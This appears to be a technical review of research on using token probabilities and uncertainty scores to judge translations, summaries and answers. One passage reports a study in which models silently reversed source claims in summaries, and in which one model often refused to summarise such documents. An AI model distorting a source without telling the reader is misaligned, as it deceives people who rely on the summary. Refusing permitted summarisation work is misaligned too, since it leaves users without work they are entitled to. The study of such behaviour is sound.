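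Of these, 118 were fully detached from the source. For example, a sentence about moving into the rooms and opening the windows became "The staff were very friendly and helpful." Another 90 were strongly detached but kept some link to the source. In one, a complaint about bus and underground fares in Stockholm became a remark about a hotel in the centre of Stockholm. The other 86 repeated words or phrases wrongly, such as "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia."

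Mean log-probability found more hallucinations than any other method that worked without a reference. It did about as well as COMET, which compares the translation with a human one. Methods designed specifically for hallucinations did worse:

- A rule that counts repeated phrases raised no false alarms but caught only 32 of the 86 repetitive translations.
- A rule that looks for the same output given for several different sources flagged 10 hallucinations and 37 other translations, 18 of them correct.
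- A model trained to spot hallucinated words mostly flagged correct translations.
- A method that looks for source words the network had largely ignored came second to mean log-probability, but most of the hallucinations it found were ones that mean log-probability had found too.

The most surprising failure was COMET-QE, a trained estimator from the same family as COMET-Kiwi. It was as good as COMET at finding ordinary errors but found less than half as many hallucinations, and it missed almost all the fully detached ones. Guerreiro and colleagues point to its training data, which contained few translations this bad.

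Mean log-probability is better suited to selecting translations for further checking than to rejecting them outright. In a random sample of 200 translations flagged by this measure, 33% were correct. Guerreiro and colleagues used dropout to generate ten new versions of each and kept the one that COMET-QE scored highest. The share of correct translations rose to 85%, and the number of hallucinations fell to about a third of what it had been. COMET-QE was better than log-probability at choosing among the new versions, even though it had been poor at detecting hallucinations.

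### Detached sentences and wrong names

A translation system computes each next-token distribution from both the source and the words it has already written. If the source is about ticket prices, a translation about a hotel conflicts with it at many positions, so several tokens are likely to have low probabilities. A wrong name in an otherwise accurate translation affects only one or two tokens.

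If every token in a correct 20-token translation has a probability of 0.8, the mean log-probability is −0.22. If one token is a wrong name with probability 0.1, the mean falls to −0.33, the same as for a correct translation whose tokens each have a probability of about 0.72. If instead half the tokens have a probability of 0.3 because they conflict with the source, the mean falls to −0.71. In the German–English data, the trained word-level model that had done badly on hallucinations was the best detector of wrong names.

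Repetitive translations were a partial exception. COMET and COMET-QE did best on these, perhaps because repetition makes the repeated tokens more probable, which raises the mean.

A fluent hallucination can also have a high probability. The words after "The staff were very", for example, are easy to predict whatever the source says. In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) found that this can make the system's probability useless for detecting hallucinations. They translated TED talks from English to Chinese and European Union legislation from German to English, using systems trained on other kinds of text. The table shows the AUROC of three methods for separating detached translations from the rest.

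| Method | English–Chinese | German–English |
|---|---|---|
| System's own probability | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| COMET-QE | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Classifier using the influence of each source word | 0.97 | 0.91 |

On the legal texts, a hallucination had a higher probability than another translation more often than not. Xu and colleagues observed that faithful translations could score badly because they contained rare words, while hallucinations made up of common words could score well. A threshold they set using artificial errors caught 92% of the hallucinations in the Chinese set and 3% of those in the English set.

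The difference in domain probably explains much of the disagreement with Guerreiro and colleagues, who tested their system on the kind of text it was trained on. Legal terms that are rare in the training data lower the probability of good translations, so a low value no longer distinguishes bad translations from good ones. The way Xu and colleagues selected examples may also have contributed. They chose many because COMET and other metrics gave them low scores, which could favour the closely related COMET-QE and fill the test with faithful translations that looked suspicious. Mean log-probability may therefore not find hallucinations in a new domain, even if it does so on familiar text.

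### Training likelihood to follow quality

The systems in those studies were small by current standards and could only translate. Large language models now do much of this work, and in *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, Wu, Lei and Monz (2025) tried to train them so that their likelihoods would better measure translation quality. The likelihood-based entry to WMT 2025 described in the previous section used this method.

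For a source sentence whose $k = 16$ translations have log-likelihoods $z_i$ under the model and COMET-Kiwi ratings $q_i$, the loss is the negative Pearson correlation between the two:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{z_i - \mu_z}{\sigma_z}\cdot\frac{q_i - \mu_q}{\sigma_q}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations over the 16 translations. An invented example with four translations shows what training changes.

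| Translation | Rating | Log-likelihood before | Log-likelihood after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | −10 | −12 |
| B | 0.90 | −12 | −10 |
| C | 0.80 | −14 | −14 |
| D | 0.60 | −16 | −16 |

Making B more probable than A raises the correlation from 0.4 to 0.8, so the loss falls from −0.4 to −0.8. Because the correlation depends only on relative values, the model could keep it high while making all four translations extremely improbable. The full loss therefore includes an ordinary cross-entropy term for the highest-rated translation.

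Training on only 2,009 English sentences per target language improved the translations as well as the scores. For English–Chinese, bilingual annotators preferred the new model's output in 106 of 200 cases and the original's in 32. Before training, beam search gave worse results than sampling ten translations and using COMET-Kiwi to select the best. After training, it was about as good as selecting from 100 samples. Training had made the model's most probable outputs better, whereas in older systems the most probable translation was often empty.

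Other ways of improving the models did less to make their likelihoods better measures of quality. Increasing model size from 7 to 13 billion parameters generally improved the translations but barely changed how well likelihood tracked human ratings. Fine-tuning on more good translations slightly raised the rank correlation for English–German, but did not produce similar gains in every language.

### The WMT 2025 evaluation

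A model trained this way had beaten a smaller COMET-Kiwi on English–German, but that success did not carry over to the 2025 quality estimation task. Lavie and colleagues compared 48 scoring systems, some of which had access to references. The table gives results for five that did not, averaged over the 14 language pairs for which other systems had references. The system column measures agreement with people on which of two translation systems is better overall. The segment column measures agreement on which of two translations of the same text is better, or whether they are tied.

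| Scoring method | System | Segment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.849 | 0.489 | 0.669 |
| MetricX-25, reference-free version | 0.681 | 0.524 | 0.602 |
| Estimator that reads only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 | 0.533 |
| COMET-Kiwi | 0.526 | 0.484 | 0.505 |
| Likelihood trained to match quality | 0.466 | 0.464 | 0.465 |

MetricX-25 is a useful comparison because both entries started from the same 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. Juraska and colleagues fine-tuned theirs to predict human ratings, whereas Wu and Monz trained only on COMET-Kiwi's ratings and used likelihood as the score. Wu and Monz also trained on the test's source texts, newly translated by GPT-4o mini, which should have reduced any problem of unfamiliar domains. Their entry still did worse than an estimator that is not given the source text and so cannot check whether a translation preserves its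 meaning.

The contrast with the earlier English–German result may come partly from how the scores were evaluated. In a correlation over many different source sentences, a score can do well by separating easy sentences from hard ones. This does not help on the WMT segment measure, which compares only translations of the same text. A likelihood score may be reasonably good at identifying sentences that are hard to translate but poor at ranking two fluent translations of the same sentence.

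Self-preference is another possible cause, since Wu and Monz entered the same model as a translator, but the results suggest that it was not the main one. Lavie and colleagues repeated the system comparison using mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services, leaving out translators that developers had probably tuned to do well on automatic metrics. The result rose for MetricX-25 (from 0.681 to 0.747) and COMET-Kiwi (from 0.526 to 0.551) but fell for the likelihood score (from 0.466 to 0.374). If this smaller set excluded Wu and Monz's own translator, which they had tuned on COMET-Kiwi, removing its inflated scores should have improved the likelihood score's result. The remaining translators included models much larger than Gemma 3 12B, so the drop would fit Thompson and Post's suggestion that a model has trouble judging translators stronger than itself.

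The likelihood score did better at finding catastrophic translations, those that people rated below 10 out of 100. On Serbian, it reached an F1 of 0.69, where 1 means that a method finds every catastrophic translation without false alarms, compared with 0.55 for COMET-Kiwi, 0.51 for the reference-free MetricX-25 and 0.86 for a second human annotator. Some systems had translated into Serbian using the Latin script instead of the requested Cyrillic, and such text is presumably very improbable under a model that has been asked for Cyrillic. But on Icelandic and Russian, the likelihood score was worse than both trained estimators. Its 0.76 on Egyptian Arabic is weak evidence that it can detect bad translations, because an estimator that read only the source text scored the same.

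### Familiar and unfamiliar domains

Trained estimators such as COMET-Kiwi and MetricX-25 have an advantage on texts similar to the WMT data they were trained on. Lavie and colleagues warn that they do worse in unseen domains and tend to give low scores to any translation into a language whose translations are usually poor. The gap between the trained estimators and the likelihood score also narrowed on the two language pairs without references, English–Italian and English–Maasai, where the reference-free MetricX-25 averaged 0.554, COMET-Kiwi 0.501 and the likelihood score 0.485.

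BoostedProb and the Sigmoid Head beat COMET-Kiwi in Dinh and Niehues's biomedical test. Probability scores therefore seem most useful for specialised texts and for languages without rated translations, provided that the scores allow for several good wordings. A developer would still need some rated translations to check the scores, because the hallucinations in the legal texts show that an unfamiliar domain can also reverse the ranking. WMT (2026) continued the evaluation task, focusing on judging translations in context, which is another difficulty for methods that score each sentence separately.

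## Results in summarisation

Unlike a translation, a summary has to leave out most of its source, so two good summaries of the same article can differ in content as well as wording. A model has to divide its probability among all the good summaries. Token probability can also favour copying. Suppose one summary repeats a trivial sentence from the article with a probability of 0.95 per token, and another puts the main point in new words with 0.60 per token. Their mean log-probabilities are −0.05 and −0.51, so the trivial summary scores better, and a test of faithfulness would not detect the mistake.

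### Entropy and copying

Xu, Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Understanding Neural Abstractive Summarization Models via Uncertainty*, measured models' uncertainty when they copy from the article. They used two pretrained models, BART and PEGASUS, fine-tuned on two news datasets, CNN/DailyMail and XSum. CNN/DailyMail summaries mostly reuse the article's wording, while XSum summaries are single sentences that paraphrase heavily. The table gives the median token entropy, in natural-log units, separately for steps that produced a word pair found in the article and steps that produced a new pair.

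| Dataset | Pair found in the article | New pair |
|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.95 | 2.27 |
| XSum | 1.20 | 1.75 |

The CNN/DailyMail medians correspond to about 2.6 and 9.7 equally likely options. On that dataset, entropy was highest at the start of a sentence and dropped within its first fifth. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models choose a sentence to copy in a few uncertain steps and then reproduce it with little uncertainty. Specific details such as "16 felony counts" had entropies below 0.1 per token.

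The average token probability or entropy of a summary depends heavily on how much the model copied from the article, and gives little weight to the steps that determine what the summary covers. High entropy at those steps is also hard to interpret, because the article may contain several sentences worth including.

Copying may hide a model's uncertainty. *To Point or Not to Point* (2021) studied an older type of summariser with separate components for copying and generating words. The model tended to give the generating component less weight when that component was less certain. The correlation between the component's uncertainty and its weight was −0.47 on CNN/DailyMail and −0.55 on XSum. If newer models also copy when they are uncertain about phrasing, their low entropy while copying is a poor indicator of the summary's quality.

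### Where unsupported content begins

van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, asked whether entropy rises where a summary departs from its source. They used 500 XSum reference summaries in which annotators had marked content that the article did not support. Two models, a fine-tuned BART and a Transformer trained only on XSum, then computed the next-token distribution at every position.

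| Tokens | Average entropy, one model | Average entropy, other model |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 2.39 | 3.81 |
| First token of an unsupported passage | 3.11 | 4.20 |
| Later tokens of that passage | 2.45 | 3.74 |

The paper's text and appendix identify the two models differently, but the pattern is the same for both. Entropy rises at the first unsupported token and then returns to about its usual level, so averaging over the whole passage would hide the rise. These differences are between averages and don't show how many false alarms a threshold would raise. People, not models, wrote the summaries, so the result is only indirect evidence about content that a model invents.

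Van der Poel and colleagues suspected that an uncertain model falls back on words that are common in its training data, whatever the article says. Their remedy is to subtract the log-probability that a second model, which does not see the article, gives to the same token. When the entropy is above a threshold, a candidate token's score is

$$\log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) - \lambda \log P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

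and otherwise it is the first term alone. With $\lambda = 1$, this is the pointwise mutual information between the token and the article, which measures how much the article raised the token's probability.

Suppose an article reports a crash near Abergavenny, a small Welsh town, and the model has written "A man died in a crash near". The probabilities in this example are invented, but 0.13 is roughly the $\lambda$ that the researchers chose for the Transformer.

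| Next word | Probability with the article | Probability without it | Log-probability with the article | Score, $\lambda = 1$ | Score, $\lambda = 0.13$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | 0.30 | 0.20 | −1.20 | 0.41 | −0.99 |
| Abergavenny | 0.25 | 0.001 | −1.39 | 5.52 | −0.49 |

"London" has the higher probability, but the article made it only 1.5 times as likely, while it made "Abergavenny" 250 times as likely. The subtraction therefore ranks "Abergavenny", the right town, first. But it can also favour a wrong word merely because the word is rare.

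Using this score to generate summaries had small and uncertain benefits. For the Transformer, one automatic measure of factuality rose from 0.155 to 0.167 and another fell from 0.221 to 0.193. In an example about a driver who killed an off-duty police support officer, the subtraction changed the wording of the Transformer's summary from "the death of a man" to "killed a couple".

The subtraction also added little to plain log-probability for scoring finished text. On the annotated summaries, the Transformer gave supported tokens an average log-probability of −3.58 and the first tokens of unsupported passages −5.62, a gap of 2.04. The subtraction widened this gap to 2.24, and widened BART's from 1.33 to 1.39.

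A later method, *PrefixNLI* (2025), checks faithfulness directly. A trained entailment model estimates the probability that the article supports the summary so far, including the candidate token. The method then multiplies the log-odds of that estimate by a chosen weight and adds the result to the token's logit. An estimate of 0.9 raises the logit by 2.2 times the weight, and an estimate of 0.1 lowers it by the same amount.

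### Names that are not in the article

Content in a summary can be true even if the source article does not support it. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, labelled 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in 800 XSum summaries written by BART. The articles did not support about 30% of the items, but slightly more than half of those unsupported items were true. In one case, "Mr Juncker" in the article became "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker" in the summary. A reader might welcome the addition, but a strict test of faithfulness would count it as an error.

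Cao and colleagues hid each item in a summary and had two models predict it, one from the rest of the summary and the other from the article as well. A simple classifier then combined the probabilities the two models gave the item with a check of whether it appeared in the article. The table gives F1 scores, where 100 is perfect, for the full classifier and for versions with one input removed.

| Inputs to the classifier | Detecting unsupported items | Detecting false items |
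|---|---|---|
| All three | 91.9 | 81.8 |
| Without the probability that ignores the article | 91.3 | 80.1 |
| Without the probability given the article | 91.1 | 70.3 |
| Without the check for the item in the article | 74.8 | 77.2 |

Searching the article for the item was enough on its own to detect unsupported items, with a score of 91.7. The probabilities helped to tell true items from false ones, and most of the benefit came from the probability given the article. As with the subtraction score, the probability without the article added only a little.

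An item's probability given the article also depends on the facts the model learned in training. Many true but unsupported items had a high probability under a model trained on XSum and a very low one under a model trained on CNN/DailyMail, probably because XSum contains the same facts in other BBC articles. The classifier may therefore work less well on subjects that its training data did not cover.

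The test left out 55 items that appeared in the article but were misused in the summary, such as a man's home town given as the location of a power station. A model can copy such a name from the article, so these errors may well have high probabilities. Cao and colleagues also scored each summary by its most doubtful item. These scores had a correlation with human judgements of factuality of 0.18 on one dataset and 0.27 on another. Both correlations were higher than those of the other automatic measures in the comparison, but still weak.

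### Withholding uncertain summaries

Even a weak score could be useful for deciding which summaries a system should withhold. Zablotskaia, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *On Uncertainty Calibration and Selective Generation in Probabilistic Neural Summarization*, fine-tuned a T5 model with 220 million parameters on three datasets. They counted a summary as good if its ROUGE-1 score, which measures the overlap of single words with the reference, was above 40. The AUROC of the mean log-probability was 0.73 on XSum, but 0.60 on CNN/DailyMail and on stories from Reddit. Copying may explain the lower figure on CNN/DailyMail, since a copied sentence gets a high log-probability whether or not the reference includes the same content.

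Averaging over ten dropout passes raised the AUROC to 0.75, 0.62 and 0.70 respectively, but it also lowered the ROUGE-1 of the Reddit summaries from 26.1 to 24.3. Averaging ten separately trained models gave no improvement on CNN/DailyMail.

The XSum result is much better than the near-random ones in the LM-Polygraph benchmark. One possible reason is that T5 had been trained on XSum summaries, whereas LM-Polygraph used general base models. Such a model should give high probability to sentences in the BBC's style, which are also likely to share more words with a BBC reference summary. Log-probability would then predict ROUGE without necessarily indicating whether a summary was accurate.

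In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) tested what happens on unfamiliar text. They trained PEGASUS on XSum and had it summarise BBC articles, CNN/DailyMail articles, Reddit stories and casual dialogues. Three people rated each of 100 summaries per source from 1 to 5. The last four columns show Kendall's rank correlation with the ratings, with signs set so that higher is better.

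| Source | Average rating | Perplexity | Entailment | Distance from training data | Perplexity and distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | 3.5 | 0.256 | 0.337 | 0.053 | 0.250 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 3.1 | 0.186 | 0.308 | 0.177 | 0.350 |
| Reddit | 2.3 | 0.081 | 0.226 | 0.214 | 0.168 |
| Dialogues | 1.9 | 0.068 | 0.132 | 0.314 | 0.237 |
| All four | 2.7 | 0.300 | 0.381 | 0.385 | 0.415 |

The entailment score comes from a separate model that predicts whether the source supports the summary. The distance score compares PEGASUS's internal representation of the summary with its representations of the training summaries and of summaries it generated for general web text. The last column is the sum of the percentile ranks of perplexity and distance.

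Perplexity was least informative on the dialogues and Reddit stories, where the summaries were worst and a warning would have been most useful. With 100 summaries per source, a correlation below 0.1 could easily be due to chance. Perplexity looks better on the combined data, as it did on the pooled tasks in LM-Polygraph, mainly because one type of text, here the dialogue summaries, tended to have both high perplexity and low ratings.

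Perplexity was also a poor signal that newspaper articles from another publisher were unfamiliar to the model. Summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles tended to have slightly lower perplexity than summaries of BBC articles, although people rated them lower. For some CNN/DailyMail articles, the model wrote only "All images are copyrighted." In two examples that Ren and colleagues print, this sentence received the lowest possible rating. It looks like a stock phrase from BBC web pages, and once the model has written "All images", the rest is presumably easy to predict. The distance score can help in such cases because it does not depend on how predictable the words are.

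### How the quality measure changes the result

Whether perplexity or entailment is the better signal depends on the measure of quality. When Ren and colleagues discarded the summaries with the worst scores, entailment did better than perplexity on human ratings (an area under the quality curve of 0.469 against 0.458) but worse on ROUGE-1 (0.207 against 0.221).

He, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Trust the Performance Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Text Summarization?*, tested 14 uncertainty methods against 31 quality measures. The table shows the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) of two methods on Llama 2's summaries of emails. The quality measures include UniEval, a trained evaluator, and SummaC, which checks summaries using entailment.

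| Quality measure | Sequence probability | Mean token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| SummaC | −0.13 | −0.04 |
| UniEval, consistency | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| UniEval, fluency | −0.05 | −0.38 |
| GPT-3.5, consistency with the reference | −0.25 | −0.01 |
| GPT-3.5, consistency with the email | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Average of all 31 | −0.05 | 0.06 |

Sequence probability appeared somewhat useful when measured with ROUGE-L but worse than random when measured with SummaC. The result also changed sign when GPT-3.5, judging by the same criterion, compared the summary with the email instead of the reference. As in the *CoCoA* tests, a summary can be faithful to its source but include different content from the reference.

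Against human annotations of 100 dialogue summaries, He and colleagues report that uncertainty methods struggled to reach a positive PRR. They ran each experiment only once, so the small differences in their table may not be reliable.

Longer summaries can be judged sentence by sentence or as a whole. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) applied the same faithfulness checker both ways to 300 summaries, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.79. Sentence-level scores were usually slightly higher, probably because accurate sentences raised the average of summaries that also contained errors.

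### Omissions and silent changes

An omitted fact has no tokens in the summary, so it has no probability to check. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, tested whether the likelihood of the whole summary reveals the omission. They removed one fact from each of 80 reference summaries of meetings, then had four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters score the original and altered versions by forced decoding. Mean log-probability detected the omission with an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.60. Qwen2.5 14B did barely better than the older Falcon 7B, which gives little sign that mean log-probability is more useful with newer models.

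Their own method changes the source and keeps the summary fixed. It replaces the fact in the source, for example turning "three quarters" into "two thirds", and measures how far the summary's mean log-probability $\bar{\ell}$ falls:

$$\Delta = \bar{\ell}(\text{summary} \mid \text{original source}) - \bar{\ell}(\text{summary} \mid \text{altered source})$$

If the score of a summary that includes the fact falls from −1.20 to −1.50, $\Delta$ is 0.30. If the score of one that omits it falls from −1.25 to −1.27, $\Delta$ is only 0.02, which suggests an omission. This method resembles the earlier subtraction score but removes one fact instead of the whole source. Averaging over up to three replacements gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, compared with 0.64 for the best method that examined only the texts.

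Much of this signal came from shared wording. Rewording the fact in the source without changing its meaning also altered the summary's likelihood. When Karkehabadi and colleagues subtracted this effect from the single-replacement score, the AUROC fell to between 0.59 and 0.62. Their method also requires someone to specify which fact to check. The models received at most 3,500 characters of each source, so the results may not carry over to long documents.

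Training on human preferences has introduced another kind of error. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) had models summarise documents whose central claim conflicted with what the models had learned. A faithful summary reports such a claim as written and keeps any disclaimer clearly separate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarised only 67% of these documents faithfully, though many of its failures were open refusals. Tulu 3 70B more often reversed the claim without telling the reader. On safety-related documents, it did this 6% of the time after training on example answers and 47% after preference training.

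These models used greedy decoding, so each word of a reversed claim was the most probable next word. The model's probabilities may therefore be a poor signal of these reversals, and checking the summary against the source is safer.

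## Results in question answering and reasoning

Token probabilities are more likely to indicate quality in factual question answering than in translation or summarisation, because an answer is usually either right or wrong and most words in a short answer affect which it is. Mathematics problems also have right and wrong answers, but a model may write hundreds of tokens of working before it reaches one. A score for the whole output then combines the few tokens where the solution could have gone wrong with many that were easy to predict.

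### The probability of one short answer

If a model answers "Edinburgh" and stops, the sequence probability mostly reflects the probability of the name. Researchers have often left this score out of their comparisons. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024) point out in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* that the papers introducing semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT had no single-answer baseline, and that several others had only a length-normalised one. Without this score as a baseline, readers cannot tell whether sampling ten answers is worth the computation.

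They also give a theoretical reason for using the score. Sequence entropy comes from judging predictions by the logarithm of the probability given to an output. If a prediction instead counts only as a hit or a miss, the model's uncertainty becomes

$$1 - \max_{y} P(y \mid x)$$

which is the chance that a random sample differs from the most likely output. Greedy decoding gives an approximation to that output, so the score they propose is simply the total surprisal of the greedy answer. It is also easier to estimate than entropy. In a simulation with a vocabulary of 20 tokens and texts of four tokens, they could calculate the true values over all 160,000 possible texts. Greedy decoding usually came close to the true maximum, while estimates of the entropy still varied widely with several samples.

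Tests of the greedy answer's score covered trivia, Google search questions and simple arithmetic problems, using base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Falcon Mamba 7B. The score's average AUROC was 0.721. The best of the five other measures, a form of semantic entropy that counts how many of ten samples share each meaning, averaged 0.707. The greedy answer's score was the best in 13 of 18 settings.

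The advantage was clearest for short phrases graded by word overlap with the reference, where the scores were 0.83 and 0.81. When a language model judged the answers, the gap narrowed, with scores of 0.72 and 0.71. Word overlap and sequence probability share a length bias, which may explain part of the larger gap. When the models answered in full sentences, which can be worded in many ways, the averages were only 0.62 and 0.61, and the greedy answer's score was the best for three of the six models.

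A later study from the same group makes the result look less decisive. Ielanskyi and colleagues averaged over several model judges and counted how often each method ranked in the top three on question answering. The greedy answer's probability did so 37.5% of the time, and a length-normalised version of semantic entropy did so 56.2% of the time. When each method was scored with the correctness measure that favoured it most, the figures were 68.8% and 66.7%. The probability of one short answer therefore seems to rival repeated sampling, but these results don't show that it is generally better.

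Someone who can afford the samples can combine the two. Vashurin and colleagues multiply an answer's surprisal by its average dissimilarity to the other samples:

$$u = u_{\text{surprisal}} \cdot \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \bigl(1 - \text{similarity}(y, y^{(i)})\bigr)$$

The score multiplies an answer's surprisal by one minus its average similarity to the samples, so an answer with a surprisal of 2 scores 0.2 if the similarity is 0.9 and 1.2 if it is 0.4. On four question sets, where the answer scored was the most probable of several samples, this raised the PRR of perplexity from 0.53–0.63 to 0.57–0.65, depending on the model. Semantic entropy, which also combines probabilities with agreement, reached 0.40–0.48. One likely reason is that semantic entropy describes the question as a whole, while the product describes the particular answer.

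### Short answers, long answers and false premises

Most of these tests cover questions with a brief reference answer. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compares 46 methods on four kinds of task: answering short questions based on Wikipedia, writing long answers about Wikipedia topics, staying faithful to a given text, and declining to describe things that do not exist. The table gives the average AUROC for three older post-trained models, Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B.

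| Score | Short answers | Long answers | Faithfulness to a text | Nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Perplexity | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Self-certainty | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
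| Number of tokens | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

On short answers, sequence probability was close to the best of these scores and clearly better than counting tokens. The models answered only 7% to 14% of these questions correctly. On long answers, sequence probability was only slightly better than guessing. Agnimo and colleagues counted a long answer as bad if it had both too few supported claims and too many unsupported ones, and a single score for a page of text is a crude way to detect that.

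Answer length explains much of the results in the last two columns. Answers that accept a false premise tend to be longer than refusals, so the number of tokens alone did better than sequence probability, and perplexity, which divides by length, did worse than guessing. Length also mattered for faithfulness. For Llama 2 13B, the share of answers with unsupported content rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of answers to 85% in the longest. When Agnimo and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, sequence probability was near or below chance for both Llama models. For Mistral it still reached 0.64 to 0.75, so it carried information beyond length in that model.

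The ranking of methods on one task was a poor predictor of their ranking on another. For a given model, the rank correlation between two tasks averaged only 0.09 to 0.13. But some of the better methods gave nearly the same information. The pairwise correlations among sequence probability, claim-conditioned probability, and the product of surprisal and dissimilarity were all at least 0.78, so it makes sense for a developer to start with whichever of the three needs the least computation.

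### How long reasoning hides a mistake

Most tokens in a worked solution are routine. They copy numbers from the line above, complete common phrases or carry out steps that the previous step has already settled. A solution of 1,000 tokens might contain 990 routine tokens, each with a probability of 0.98, and ten that are real decisions, such as which formula to use. If the model gives each decision a probability of 0.9, the mean log-probability is −0.021. If it is more uncertain and gives each 0.3, the mean is −0.032. Lowering the probability of each routine token from 0.98 to 0.97 in the first solution would have almost the same effect (−0.031), although this change would have no bearing on whether the solution is right.

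The total log-probability keeps the full difference between the two solutions, −21.1 for the confident one and −32.0 for the unsure one. But it also falls with every routine token, so another 544 routine tokens of explanation would lower the confident solution's total to that of the unsure one.

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, 2026) report figures from long runs of AI agents that fit this pattern. They compared tasks with a well-defined procedure, such as training a model to predict material properties, with tasks such as working out a molecule's structure from its spectra. GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, had a mean log-probability of −0.20 on the first kind and −0.27 on the second, which correspond to typical token probabilities of 0.82 and 0.76. The difference in difficulty was much larger. On the spectra task and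 a chemical analysis task, the chance that all of four to six attempts would succeed was below 5%. The mean log-probability fell on the harder tasks, but differences in style could easily hide a gap this small.

Looking only at the final answer avoids the routine tokens but creates another problem. The chain rule splits the probability of reasoning $r$ followed by answer $a$ into two factors:

$$P(r, a \mid x) = P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r)$$

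The probability of the answer tokens is the second factor, which takes the reasoning as given. If a model works out 17 × 24 as 398 instead of 408 and then has to add 12, "410" follows correctly from the mistake and may have a probability of 0.99. The probability of the answer to the question itself is an average over all the ways the model might have reasoned:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r)$$

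The probability that a model gives a particular answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the solutions that end in that answer. There are too many solutions to compute this sum, but sampling many of them and counting how often each answer appears gives an estimate. Agreement between samples can therefore reveal uncertainty that the token probabilities in the last line of a single solution do not show.

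### Probability and correctness at four levels

Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, measured how sequence probability relates to correctness, depending on what is varied. They tested 14 base and post-trained models of up to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, using up to 500 questions from each of six benchmarks. The benchmarks covered competition mathematics (MATH500), graduate-level science (GPQA), three subjects from a general exam (MMLU), medicine (MedQA), programming (HumanEval) and following formatting instructions (IFEval).

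Their eight decoding methods all favour probable text in some way. Four work on one token at a time: sampling at a low temperature, and three rules that exclude unlikely tokens before sampling. Beam search and best-of-N, which samples N outputs and keeps the most probable, look for the single most probable output. The other two, scalable power sampling and power-SMC, approximate a distribution that raises the probability of each whole output to a power $\alpha$ greater than 1:

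$$P_\alpha(y \mid x) \propto P(y \mid x)^{\alpha}$$

Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature. Suppose a model starts with A (probability 0.6) or B (0.4), and that ten equally likely continuations can follow A but only one can follow B. A temperature of 0.25 raises the share of A from 60% to 84%, because it sharpens the first choice without regard to what follows. Power sampling with $\alpha = 4$ instead raises the share of B from 40% to 99.5%, because it sharpens the probabilities of whole outputs, and B's single output has a probability of 0.4 while each of A's has 0.06.

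| What varies | What stays fixed | Relation between probability and correctness |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Model, benchmark, method and setting | Mostly positive |
| The method's setting | Model, benchmark and method | Positive and negative about equally often |
| The method | Model and benchmark | Inconsistent |
| The sampled answer | Model, method, setting and question | Centred on zero |

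Across the questions in a benchmark, more probable outputs tended to be correct more often. The relation was strongest on MATH500 and weaker on the science, medicine, programming and general exam questions. The decoding method made little difference, except for beam search, whose implementation divides scores by length. The relation also changed little when Zenn and Geiping used log-probability per token, so it probably isn't explained entirely by hard problems needing longer solutions.

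IFEval was the main exception. Base models had a negative correlation there, often a large one, while post-trained models had a small positive one. Zenn and Geiping suggest this may be because base models have seen little training text in which someone follows such instructions. If a prompt asks for a paragraph without commas, the most natural continuation still contains commas, so it has a high probability even though it is wrong.

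The near-perfect correlation reported for one model on MATH500 needs careful interpretation because it was calculated from group averages. The outputs were sorted into ten groups by log-probability, and averaging within each group removes most of the noise. If accuracy rose in even steps from 45% in the lowest group to 55% in the highest, the correlation could be close to 1 even though log-probability would be nearly useless for judging a single answer. Rank correlations over individual outputs showed the same pattern across benchmarks but were less extreme.

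Changing a method's settings almost always changed how probable its outputs were, but higher probability went with lower accuracy about as often as with higher accuracy. Power sampling reliably found more probable outputs than the simple baseline of sampling at a temperature of 0.25, but it was not always more accurate. Even when Zenn and Geiping chose each method's best setting in hindsight, no method reliably beat that baseline across the benchmarks.

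For the last row of the table, they drew 32 answers to each question at a temperature of 0.25 and correlated probability with correctness among those answers. The correlations were spread evenly around zero on every benchmark except MATH500, where the average was positive. The correlations tended to be higher for questions that the model mostly answered correctly, but they overlapped a lot with those for other questions.

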